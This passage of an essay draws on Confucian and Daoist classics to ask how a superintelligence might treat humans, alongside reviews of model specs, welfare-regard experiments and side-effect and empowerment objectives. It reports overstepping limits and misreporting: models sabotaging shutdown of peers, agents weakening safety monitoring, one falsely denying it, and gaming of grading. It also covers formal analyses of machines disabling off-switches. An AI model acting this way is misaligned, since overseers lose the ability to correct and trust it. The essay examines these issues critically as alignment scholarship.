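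*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for empathy in three small language models, including an "uncensored" one without safety training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.996 on the uncensored model, about as well as on the others. The study concludes that its probes detect genuine empathic reasoning and not a by-product of safety training, but finding the concept of empathy in a model doesn't show that the model cares.

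Researchers working on Confucian values must first decide what to measure. *PICACO* (2025), which searches for instructions that make a language model express several values at once, includes Confucianism among its test cases. It translates Confucianism into four values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list: benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. Humaneness becomes benevolence, and righteousness becomes conformity on the grounds that righteousness requires people to adjust their thoughts and actions to social expectations.

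By that standard, Liangqiu Ju, who approved whatever the Duke of Qi approved, would be a fairly good Confucian, and Yan Ying, who contradicted the duke, a worse one. But the *Xunzi* teaches that a son should follow what is right rather than his father, which conflicts with valuing conformity. A model that scored well on these four values might be kind and law-abiding, but the score would not show whether it would tell its user that a plan was bad. *C-VARC* (2025), a large collection of Chinese value rules for training and testing models, covers national, societal and personal values, so it reflects the values of present-day China more than Confucian ones.

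A better test would score how a model acts in conflicts the classics discuss, such as when a ruler wants praise for a bad policy, a parent gives a harmful order, or a weaker neighbour refuses help. It would need cases where flattery and humaneness lead to different answers.

### How the laboratories specify character

The leading laboratories now write down the character they want their models to have. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

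Two of the core values in OpenAI's revised Model Spec, human agency and care, are close to the concerns of this literature. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a model supports human agency by helping people understand their situation and make and carry out their own choices. A caring model considers how its work affects everyone involved, keeps to social and professional norms, and works reliably. This is the care of a conscientious professional, and its attention to norms resembles ritual propriety at least as much as humaneness. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the framework, much as loyalty to an assigned role comes first in Liu's code for robots. The revision also adds a principle that models should cooperate when humans monitor, correct or stop them, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*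 (日本時事新聞, 2026).

*OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully live up to its Model Spec and says it is exploring new training methods. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The vat experiment shows why this matters, since an example in which every motive leads to the same action can't teach a model which motive to have.

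Anthropic published the current constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. The company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and it explains the rules it does impose. One reason it gives is that training on a narrow rule can produce a broad trait. If developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this was no use to the person, Claude might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The constitution still contains a few absolute prohibitions. For now, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when its wider ethical judgement would favour doing so, because training may have given it bad values that nobody has noticed. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part, but it should not resist through deception or sabotage.

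This last rule is close to what the gentler Confucian texts expect of a son or minister who disagrees. The worry about narrow rules also resembles the Confucian view that small habits form a person's character. Neither resemblance is evidence of Confucian influence, since parents and teachers in many cultures explain their reasons and worry about what children learn from petty rules.

The comparison with moral cultivation breaks down because Xunzi's students change themselves, while a model is changed by its developers. *The Paradoxical Production of Moral Heteronomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Chinese critique of Anthropic's work, argues that the company's approach is paradoxical because it uses external control to try to produce an agent that governs itself. To resolve the paradox, the paper draws on Xunzi's account of moral training and suggests that external control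 might gradually turn into "functional autonomy" if developers treat it as scaffolding. In *Moral Endogeneity in Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also propose developing morality in stages, but they take the stages from the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. They describe language models as good at understanding morality but weak and unstable in moral judgement.

The scaffolding metaphor at least suggests testing a model by removing its instructions, monitors and rewards one by one in a safe setting. The critique does not include the conditions under which the change to autonomy would occur, so that change is a hope for now.

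### How models treat weaker models

Researchers can observe how AI systems treat weaker AI systems, though not how a superintelligence treats humans. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five leading models in seven work settings for signs of "welfare regard", a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake. In one setting, a model managed a subordinate agent that received abusive comments on its code. In another, it could give up its place in a queue for computing time to let another agent make progress. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed regard in 38% of cases on average, and the other models in 27% to 32%.

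When Claude, Gemini and GPT acted as managers, they comforted a subordinate 43% of the time, but they supported a struggling peer only 14% of the time. Although the settings differed in other ways too, Cassel and colleagues suggest that a manager may feel a responsibility that a peer does not. If they are right, a Confucian design that gives the machine a role with duties towards humans could change its conduct.

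Claude also expressed more concern for larger models. When the researchers asked it to run experiments on 66 open models, the rank correlation between its concern and the number of parameters was 0.86. When asked to make a false promise to a very small model, Claude reasoned that lying to it "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". This may well be right, because a tiny model is less likely to have experiences. But a machine that thinks simpler minds matter less could eventually apply the same reasoning to humans. Humans would be safe from this if the machine used size only as a clue to whether a being can suffer, because they plainly can.

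Other results suggest that Claude's regard is partly superficial. In a setting where agents competed for resources, Claude shared with a GPT model labelled as Claude 51% of the time, but with a Claude model labelled as GPT only 15% of the time. Its visible explanations usually described sharing with agents labelled as Claude as efficient, and cited the need to focus on its own task when it refused the others. They rarely mentioned the label. Claude also became much readier to help when another agent sounded very distressed, much as King Xuan pitied the frightened ox in front of him but not the sheep he had not seen.

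Machines that care for one another could also endanger humans. Cassel and colleagues cite an experiment in which all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown by inflating its evaluations, tampering with the shutdown mechanism or copying its parameters elsewhere. They also discuss an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which roughly 700 agents joined an attack outside their assigned task. METR, an evaluation group that investigated the incident, attributed this to "a general inclination to help their peers", though commentators disagree about the cause. This fits Xunzi's point that harmony within a group gives it power over outsiders. Developers who train machines to care therefore have to test whom the machines care about and what happens when machine and human interests conflict.

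### Good conduct and lasting regard

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI with human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Forbes Australia, 2026). A model trained this way could behave humanely wherever that scored well without caring about people, like the agent that smashed the vat only because it was in the way.

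AI laboratories have recently reported cases in which models put finishing a task ahead of the limits people had set. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude, during evaluations and internal use, had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The same month, ABC News (2026) reported OpenAI's account of two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

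These cases show that a model can act against the character its developers wrote for it to complete a task, and a superintelligence would be pursuing much larger tasks. They don't show that the models wished anyone harm, since a persistent agent that misread its instructions could have done most of the same things. The false denial is harder to excuse, because a model that respected its overseers would have told them what it had done.

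Better evidence of real concern would come from situations in which concern and its imitation lead to different actions. Tong and colleagues could create such a situation just by moving the vat. With a language model, researchers would have to vary much more, including whether helping lowers its score, whether the weaker party can repay it, and whether anyone seems to be watching. They would also have to keep the model from recognizing the test. In fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the Cassel study, a model mentions that it might be in a test, but a model can suspect this without mentioning it.

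Asking models for their reasons is not enough to show why they help, since Claude rarely mentioned the labels that changed its behaviour. Researchers could instead suppress a model's internal representation of another's distress. If the model stopped helping while its other abilities stayed the same, that would be evidence that the distress had motivated its help. To learn whether the model helps in order to relieve the distress or only to stop perceiving it, they could give it an easy way to look away instead of helping.

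Researchers could also pair increasingly capable generations of a model with the same weak recipient of care and measure whether their regard for it holds steady. A decline would be a serious warning to humans, while steady regard would be mildly encouraging, although the gap in ability between today's models is much smaller than the one between a superintelligence and a person.

It is hardest to test whether a model's care would last. Developers could train a caring model further on tasks that reward something else and measure how much of its care remains. But they could not easily correct a disposition that survives retraining, so they would want such a disposition only if they were already sure it was the right one.

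## Laozi's non-interfering ruler as a model for superintelligence

A superintelligence that never learned to care about people might still treat them tolerably if it left them alone. Much of the *Daodejing* advises rulers on how to leave people alone. In *Daodejing*, his translation for students, Robert Eno (2010) reports that modern scholars do not believe Laozi ever lived. He says several very different authors probably compiled the book over perhaps a century, though "Laozi" is still a convenient name for them. Eno doubts that the book has a consistent philosophy, so anyone who models a superintelligence on it has to choose among its passages.

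### The ruler people barely notice

In chapter 17, Laozi ranks rulers by how their subjects see them. People insult the worst ruler, fear the one above him, and love and praise the second best. They know only that the best ruler is there, and when his work is complete they say, "We did it of ourselves." Hinton's machine mothers and Mencius's King Tang would rank second, since people would know how much they owed them.

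In chapter 57, Laozi argues against interference because more prohibitions make a state's people poorer, and clearer laws produce more bandits. If the ruler takes no action, the people transform themselves and create their own wealth. Chapter 61 extends the advice to foreign policy, saying that a large state should take the low place, like land downstream, which gives it control of small ones. The sage of chapter 64 helps things to be as they are in themselves and "dares not act".

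Laozi's ruler has power and work to do, so his non-interference is restraint rather than passivity. In chapter 64, Laozi tells him to deal with trouble before it appears, while it is still small and easy to disperse. In chapter 60, he compares governing a large state to cooking a small fish. Commentators usually take this to mean that the fish falls apart if the cook keeps turning it, but the cook still has to act. A superintelligence on this model might stop an epidemic at the first few cases and leave the hospitals, schools and government to people. To find those cases, though, it would have to watch everyone all the time, which many people would consider interference.

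Laozi's main argument for restraint would weaken as the ruler became more intelligent. In chapter 29 he says that nobody can control the world and that anyone who tries will ruin it. A human king has good reason to believe this, because his officials lie to him and his laws have effects he did not foresee. A superintelligence would still make some mistakes of this kind, since people react to what a ruler does, but the better it could predict them, the less this argument would restrain it. Chapter 17 suggests another reason for restraint, which does not depend on the ruler's ignorance. When people build something themselves, they achieve something that they would not have achieved if the ruler had built it for them. This would still be true under a superintelligence, but it would restrain only one that cared whether people achieved anything.

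Taking the low position is also more calculating than it sounds. In Eno's translation of chapter 61, the large state takes it to get what it wants, which is to "annex and nurture people", whereas Mencius praises the ruler's humaneness when he asks a large state to serve a small one. Laozi says in chapter 7 that the sage puts himself last and so comes first, and in chapter 36 that to seize something one must bestow it. Eno thinks the book became popular with rulers because it seemed to offer them wealth and power in return for renouncing any interest in either. A machine could likewise defer to people for as long as deference brought it more influence. To test whether a system's deference is only a tactic, developers could take away permissions it had earned through good behaviour and see whether it still deferred.

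People don't always know whether they did something themselves. A ruler they hardly notice may be leaving them free, or he may be steering them so skilfully that they can't tell. The sage of chapter 3 empties people's minds, fills their bellies and makes sure that the clever do not dare to act. In chapter 65 Laozi says that the ancients who followed the Dao used it to keep people ignorant, because people with much knowledge are hard to govern. A superintelligence could do this far better than any king by choosing what people read. A reasonable safeguard would be to require it to disclose, when asked, everything it had done to influence events. Developers could test whether present systems do so. This requirement would depart from Laozi, who says in chapter 36 that a state must not reveal its vital tools.

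### What scholars have taken from Daoism

Few scholars who apply Daoism to AI discuss how a machine should behave. In *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?* (2021), her chapter of the Berggruen volume, Robin Wang says she aims to bring ancient Daoist philosophy into a conversation about the challenges technology poses to people who already live with AI every day.

Wang's essay *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (2026) starts from chapter 41, in which the bright Dao appears dim. Wang argues that AI systems work by removing ambiguity and cannot choose to dim themselves. In her view, restraint distinguishes people from machines, because people can pause before concluding, withhold an explanation that would distort its subject, or leave a meaning open. If she is right, no machine could be Laozi's ruler. Misha Tadd, who directs a centre for Laozi research at Nankai University, has similar doubts.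 He told Chen in an interview for *How much can AI learn from the 'Tao Te Ching'?* (2026) that AI cannot reach the lived, non-verbal experience at the heart of the book.

But a machine can hold back in the sense that matters for safety. Developers already train language models to decline requests and to ask a question instead of guessing. People's safety depends more on whether this restraint lasts than on whether the model chooses it in Wang's sense.

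In *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, published in *Religions*, Paul D'Ambrosio (2025) questions the hope that developers could make a superintelligence safe by aligning it with human values. He begins with chapter 2 of the *Daodejing*, where Laozi says that once everyone knows the beautiful as beautiful, there is already the ugly. Marking some things as valuable marks everything else as less so. Ethical theories do this before anyone has looked at the situation. A follower of Kant, for example, knows in advance that consequences will not count. D'Ambrosio thinks that algorithms do it too, because they optimize for a goal, and he concludes that AI is itself an ethic. Developers who want a machine to respect privacy or honesty must first turn the idea into mathematics, and he thinks much of the idea is lost in the process.

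D'Ambrosio's best example comes from the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter a piece of candy each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She soon realized she could get more candy by making him drink more water. One writer on algorithms suggested taking candy away when she did this, but D'Ambrosio sees that as fixing a mechanism with another mechanism. A superintelligence would find loopholes that no parent or programmer had thought of.

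The example is a strong argument against trusting any one formula, but it doesn't show that developers can avoid choosing values. Even if nobody deliberately gave a machine values, it would still have whatever aims its training produced. D’Ambrosio's article is mostly about people's attitude to AI and only briefly suggests a design at the end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from their behaviour. D’Ambrosio would have the machine stay uncertain, and "enhance" people's preferences instead of maximizing their fulfilment. "Enhance" is a worrying word, since a machine that improved what people wanted would interfere with them more deeply than a tyrant does. Lasting uncertainty is a better idea, because a machine that was never sure what people wanted would have a reason to keep many possibilities open for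 them.

D'Ambrosio also translates *wu wei* as "not acting-for", meaning action that does not start from a fixed idea of what is good. A machine that followed his translation might do a great deal, while one that followed Eno's "non-action" would do very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the concept as open to interpretation, so a developer could not look up a single correct meaning.

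Other writers say less about how machines would act. Zhu and colleagues interviewed 18 Daoist priests, scholars and practitioners to find ways technology could help people reflect. A text published by Big Think likens effortless action to bottom-up machine learning, a comparison about how machines work. The idea of a superintelligence that rules as Laozi advised is therefore mostly an extrapolation from the *Daodejing*.

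### Whether leaving people alone is enough

The most troubling passage for this model is in chapter 5. Laozi says that heaven and earth are not humane and treat the things of the world as straw dogs, which were figures that people honoured during a sacrifice and threw away afterwards. The sage, he says, is not humane either and treats the people the same way. On the harshest reading, the sage leaves people alone because he doesn't care what happens to them.

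Some read the passage more gently. D'Ambrosio takes it to mean that the sage should forget about humaneness as an abstract ideal, and others take it to mean that heaven has no favourites, just as rain falls on every field. It would be good for a superintelligence to have no favourites among people, because it would not put its owner first. But heaven is impartial towards all things, and a machine equally impartial between people and the bacteria that infect them would have no reason to take the people's side.

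The straw dogs passage contrasts with chapter 67, where Laozi names compassion as the first of his three treasures, and chapter 49, where the sage takes the people's mind as his own. If Eno is right about the authorship, these chapters may be impossible to reconcile with that passage, and a developer would have to keep the compassion and drop the straw dogs. The machine would then have to care about people, which non-interference had seemed to make unnecessary.

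Rescue raises a similar difficulty. A machine that took non-interference literally would watch Mencius's child fall into the well. Laozi would not approve, because in chapter 27 he says that the sage is always good at rescuing people and so never abandons anyone. But the sage can't use naturalness to decide when to step in, since a child can fall into a well without anyone forcing it to, and people used to die of smallpox in the same natural way. One could answer that pulling the child out lets it return to its own course, whereas choosing its career would replace that course with the machine's. This distinction works in easy cases, but it helps less with a man who is drinking himself to death or a country drifting into war, because the machine would first have to decide whether they were following their own course or needed rescuing. It could ask the man what he wants, but the people of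 a country would disagree about what they want.

A machine could also starve people without ever giving them an order or entering their houses, for example by covering the farmland with solar panels. Laozi criticized rulers for a similar harm. In chapter 75 he says that people starve because their ruler takes too much in taxes, and in chapter 53 he describes a court in fine robes beside empty granaries and calls it robbery. In chapter 72 he tells the ruler not to narrow people's living space or crush their livelihood.

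Humans would be fairly safe under a superintelligence that obeyed chapter 72. But Laozi's reason there is that people who are not crushed will not find their ruler a burden, and a superintelligence need not worry about whether they do. It also would not live on what they grew, as an ancient king did. The people in Laozi's model keep their land because the ruler has few desires. He has none in chapter 57, and in chapter 46 Laozi calls the wish to acquire the greatest of faults. A machine that tried to maximize anything, even the number of theorems it proved, would always have a use for more energy. A Daoist machine would need an aim it could satisfy with a modest share of the world's resources, and it would have to stop once it had done so.

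### A penalty for side effects

Engineers have worked on the related problem of how to make a machine do its job without changing much else. Their research comes from reinforcement learning, where designers specify a reward and often forget to include things they care about. Although it does not come from Daoism, the research is useful here because it forces people to define non-interference exactly.

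Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their method attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the machine a task and also a list of other goals, which can be random. For each of these goals, the machine estimates how well it could do if it pursued that goal from now on. It loses points for any action that changes these estimates, compared with doing nothing:

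penalty(*s*, *a*) = sum over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

scale(*s*) = sum over *i* of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

score(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

*R* is the reward for the task itself. The other symbols mean the same as in Tong and colleagues' vat experiment, whose damage term was similar but counted only losses. The designer makes the machine more cautious by raising λ.

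Suppose a machine has to supply a town with electricity, and its designer lists three other goals: growing wheat, keeping fish in the lake and building houses. The numbers are invented, except for λ = 0.67, the default Turner and colleagues used.

| Action | Reward | Wheat | Fish | Houses | Penalty ÷ scale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Drain the lake and build a power station | 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
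| Put solar panels on the roofs | 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Take over the whole region's grid | 1 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The machine chooses the panels only because of the penalty. Without it, the machine would drain the lake or take over the grid, since both would score higher. Although taking over the grid would make the machine better at all three other goals, it scores lower than draining the lake because the formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If the formula penalized only losses, taking over the grid would incur no penalty and would have the highest score, 1.

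Turner and colleagues penalize gains in power as well as losses because of the off-switch. A machine that expects someone to switch it off can achieve more of almost any goal by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on the method, gives a similar reason for continuing to penalize gains. A penalty on gaining power is probably the closest this literature comes to Laozi's ruler, who does not try to grasp the world.

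The full version of the method avoided the side effect in all five of the very small grid worlds where it was tested. An ordinary learning agent went straight for its goal, pushing a crate into a corner it could not be retrieved from in one world and bumping into a person in another. The designers did not have to specify what counted as a side effect, and in one analysis as few as five random goals were enough.

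### What doing nothing means

The score depends on the baseline, the state of affairs that the machine compares its action with. Turner and colleagues tried several baselines, and some made the machine behave very strangely.

One baseline is the world's starting state, so a machine that uses it loses points even for changes that other people make. In one test, the machine stopped a pallet that was moving towards a worker. A superintelligence with this baseline would try to keep the whole world from changing, which is close to the opposite of what Laozi wanted.

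Another baseline is the world as it would have become if the machine had never acted. Turner and colleagues tested this with a vase on a conveyor belt, which would break when it reached the end. The machine saved the vase, collected a reward for doing so, and then put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the machine. By the same logic, a machine that had pulled a child out of a well would have a reason to drop the child back in.

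The researchers chose to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. This version passed all five tests, but its baseline includes whatever has already happened. If a machine had come to control the region's grid, doing nothing would mean keeping control, and the machine would lose points for handing it back. Doing nothing also never incurs a penalty, so unless rescue were part of its task, the machine could let the child drown without losing a point. Inaction can also harm people who depend on a machine. If a system that ran a hospital's ventilators did nothing, patients would die.

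Delayed effects are a problem even when the baseline is right. In the off-switch test, the machine had two steps to disable the switch. A version that looked only one step ahead disabled it. Waiting one step would still have left time to disable the switch, so the two choices looked almost the same. At the default settings, the penalty was 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have made it 250. Turner and colleagues solved this by simulating nine steps ahead. A superintelligence's plans might take years to have their effects, and the designer would need a model that could simulate them that far ahead.

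The formula's worst limitation for humans is that it measures only what the machine can do. Suppose the machine fenced off the wheat fields and kept everyone out, which is what Laozi forbids in chapter 72. It could still grow wheat there itself, so its estimate would stay at 10 and it would lose nothing.

### Preserving what people can do

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham propose measuring human abilities instead. They developed the idea further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), where they criticize impact penalties for taking the machine's perspective. They were inspired by the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which measures how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

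The machine considers a wide range of goals a person might have and estimates the chance that the person could achieve each one. In the version Heitzig and Potham favour, it squares these chances, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2 to get the person's power in bits. Someone who can be sure of achieving either of two goals has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone with an even chance at each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, so a few reliable options can count for more than a larger number of uncertain ones. The machine does not have to know what anyone wants, which roughly matches the lasting uncertainty that D'Ambrosio asked for.

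To combine the power *I* of different people, the machine calculates

*P* = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ*I*))

where a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. If everyone starts with 1 bit and ξ is 3, no gain to seven other people, however large, can make up for taking one person's last bit. To protect one person against gains by everybody else on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33. This is an unusually exact answer to the fear that a machine serving humanity would sacrifice some people for the rest, although someone would still have to choose the number.

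This measure handles both rescue and land better than attainable utility preservation does. A child at the bottom of a well can achieve almost nothing, so the machine has a reason to pull the child out. It also has a reason not to fence off the fields, because people could do less without them. But the machine would no longer practise non-interference, because it would act whenever it could add to people's power. People would probably love and praise it, and Laozi ranks that kind of ruler second.

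In a simple model, Heitzig and Potham prove that the machine would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would end its help for good. It would also disable the pause button if people would lose too much power while it was off, so people would become less able to stop it as they came to depend on it more. Turner's machine, which has no duty to help, accepts being switched off. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could reduce dependence by making the machine assume a small chance that it will one day start to act at random, or even against people. It would then have a reason to prepare them to manage without it.

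Heitzig and Potham also expect that the machine might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would keep them from cooperating, since people might achieve more with misplaced trust than with justified distrust. This is a kinder form of the ignorance in chapter 65, and they propose a further penalty to discourage it. They have not yet tested any of this on a large scale. Their evidence is proofs about small models and, for several of the behaviours, informal reasoning.

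Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested a related idea on people. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that goes wrong halfway through, and the programmer then has to repair it. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to write only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They had a language model estimate how predictable each successive piece of text was in programs that people had written. The assistant learned to supply the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If every piece has a probability of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, it writes six pieces and stops, because a seventh would bring the combined probability down to 0.48.

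In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. The assistant is a modest version of the ruler in chapter 17, since it does the dull work and the programmer can fairly say the program is their own.

The rule suits code better than it would suit the rest of life. A predictable choice can still be important to the person who makes it. It is often easy to predict how people will vote or which friends they will invite to a wedding, but they would not want a machine to make these choices for them. A superintelligence could predict far more than today's assistants can, so if it took over every choice it could predict, it would leave people very few.

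An assistant that gives one person more power may take it from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in 400 randomly generated grids of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. They measured how much influence the bystander's moves had on what happened next. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

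The highest figure came from an assistant that tried to work out the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. In the grid the researchers examined closely, it froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. An assistant with the same ability that tried to increase the user's power, without guessing the goal, produced the lowest figure. Its calculations were already based on the bystander wandering, so it had less reason to intervene.

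In another grid, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but left it there, because the user never needed to go to that corner. Yang and colleagues count this as a loss for the bystander because they compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. If they had compared it with an assistant that did nothing, they would have found no loss. Whether failing to free the bystander counts as a harm therefore depends on which baseline the designer chooses.

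Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to increase the power of the user and the bystander equally. In 106 grids where the earlier assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one improved the bystander's position in 52% and made no significant difference in the others, but the user reached fewer goals. Laozi's ruler has no particular subject to please, but a company selling this fairer assistant would be asking its customers to accept worse service for the benefit of people who had paid nothing.

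## Zhuangzi's stories of harm done by well-meaning superiors

Laozi wants rulers to hold back partly because nobody can control the world. The *Zhuangzi*, the other main Daoist classic, describes a more specific danger, that a powerful person who means to be kind may misjudge what would be kind. Three of its stories are about this mistake, and in each one it causes a death.

### The seabird, Hundun and the horses

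In chapter 18 of the *Zhuangzi* (*Perfect Enjoyment* in James Legge's translation, on the Chinese Text Project), a seabird lands outside the capital of Lu. The marquis goes out to meet it, brings it to his ancestral temple and gives it a banquet of wine, beef, mutton and pork, with ceremonial music. The bird looks dazed and miserable, eats and drinks nothing, and dies after three days. Confucius, who appears as a character in the book, explains that the marquis gave the bird the nourishment he would have wanted himself. Nourishing it as a bird would have meant letting it perch in the deep forest, float on rivers and lakes, and eat eels and small fish. He adds that fish live in water but people die in it, so they naturally like different things.

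Chapter 7 ends with the story of Shu and Hu, the emperors of the southern and northern seas, who often meet in the territory of Hundun, the emperor of the middle. Hundun hosts them generously, and they want to repay him. *Zhuangzi's "Difference Stories" and Patient Moral Relativism* (Brys, 2024) quotes a translation in which they notice that everyone else has seven holes for seeing, hearing, eating and breathing, while Hundun has none. They drill one hole in him each day, and after seven days he is dead.

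In chapter 9, horses graze, drink and leap about, and would have no use for a grand hall. The trainer Bole says he knows how to manage them. In Legge's translation, from the Chinese Text Project, the branding, clipping, bridling and stabling kill two or three in every ten. Hunger, thirst, racing and the whip bring the deaths to more than half. The survivors learn to break the shafts, spit out the bit and gnaw through the reins, which Zhuangzi calls Bole's crime.

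"Well-meaning superiors" fits some of these characters better than others. Bole wants useful horses, and Hundun is an emperor like his friends, not their inferior. But Bole, Hundun's friends and the marquis all apply their own idea of what is good to a creature that is made differently. A fisherman who shared his supper with the seabird would have fed it correctly, but only because he happened to eat fish. The marquis's power made his mistake worse, because he could afford a banquet and could keep the bird captive for three days.

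The stories also differ in how much warning the carer had. The bird refused its food. The horses resisted, and their trainer treated this as a fault to correct. Hundun had no mouth, so he had little way to object when the drilling began. Developers can test how a model responds to the first two kinds of warning. They could ask it to help someone with unusual needs, let the person's reactions show that the help is failing, and see whether the model changes its plan or tries harder to persuade the person. Hundun's case is more difficult because a superintelligence might offer people a perfect memory or a new sense, and they might not be able to tell what was wrong with it until they had it.

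### Yong Huang and the golden rule

The marquis followed the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated, since he would have enjoyed the banquet himself. Yong Huang, a philosopher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, thinks the rule fails because it assumes that people have similar needs and tastes. He finds an alternative in the *Zhuangzi* that he calls the copper rule: do to others as they would have us do to them. The rule is part of what he calls an ethics of difference.

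Huang (2018), in *Patient Moral Relativism in the Zhuangzi*, distinguishes three kinds of relativism. Right and wrong may depend on the standards of the person who acts, the person who judges the action, or the "patient", the one the action affects. He thinks the first two have serious problems and that Zhuangzi held the third.

A defender of the golden rule can restate it more generally. The marquis would want his hosts to serve food that he liked, so he should serve the bird food that it likes. This version gives the right answer about the bird, but it still starts from the carer's wishes. A machine that would be glad to have a wiser mind override its choices could conclude from it that it should override people's choices. Under the copper rule, the machine would have to find out whether people wanted that.

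The copper rule does not seem to require killing a third person when someone asks, because the killing also affects that person, who presumably does not want to die. Requests from people who are drunk or badly informed are more of a problem. Brys explains that Huang deals with them by counting only "rational desires", which require a person to know of alternatives, be able to compare them, and choose on the basis of that comparison.

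A seabird presumably has no rational desires, so Huang's rule, taken strictly, does not cover the best-known case it is based on. Zhuangzi appeals to the bird's nature instead, and Huang sometimes uses the patient's nature as the standard too. The choice of standard could matter a great deal to people under a superintelligence. In chapter 9, Zhuangzi says that when people still had their inborn nature, they lived together with the birds and beasts and had no learning. A machine that accepted this as an account of human nature might empty the cities and destroy the libraries for people's own good. If it went by people's rational desires instead, it would have to ask them first, and most would refuse.

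Brys doubts that the stories support Huang's rule. Confucius tells the seabird story because his student Yan Hui is leaving to reform the ruler of Qi by lecturing him about ancient sages. Confucius expects this to fail and perhaps to get someone killed, so Brys takes the point to be that the marquis's method was ineffective, not immoral. Nobody in the Hundun story judges Shu and Hu. Zhuangzi does condemn Bole, but for teaching horses to cheat and steal, not for ignoring what they wanted.

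Brys is probably right that the stories do not establish a theory of right and wrong by themselves. A machine that already wanted to benefit people could still learn from them, since beef does not nourish a seabird under any moral theory. But if the stories are only about effective methods, they give no reason why a machine with no wish to be kind should be kind.

### Empathy that starts from the self

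Youru Wang (2024), in *Empathy in the Zhuangzi*, reads the deaths of Hundun and the seabird as failures of empathy and attributes the seabird's death to the marquis's "blind compassion". Wang thinks Zhuangzi wants people to see things from the other's point of view. Wang's positive example is Mengsun Cai, a man known for how he conducted funerals, who wept when the mourners wept. Wang thinks he did so because he understood what they felt and what suited the occasion, not simply because he caught their grief.

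This is a problem for Zeng Yi's plan to develop a machine's empathy from its own experience. The agent in Tong and colleagues' experiment broke a vat to free a person. If the vat had held a goldfish, the agent would still have broken it and left the fish on the ground, because the agent would not have known from its own experience that fish live in water.

The marquis and the seabird at least both ate, slept and felt fear, which a superintelligence might never do. A language model's training on what people have written would make up for much of this difference, so it is less likely to misjudge human needs as badly as the marquis misjudged the bird's when he served it beef. It is more likely to make a smaller version of the same error by giving an unusual person what most people want.

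*Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) contrasts the golden rule with Mencius's approach of extending concern outwards from those nearby. Extending concern has the advantage of not requiring a machine to suppose that humans resemble it. But the marquis in Zhuangzi's story was already concerned about the bird, and he lacked knowledge of birds and some willingness to be corrected by the one in front of him.

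### Humans who serve ants

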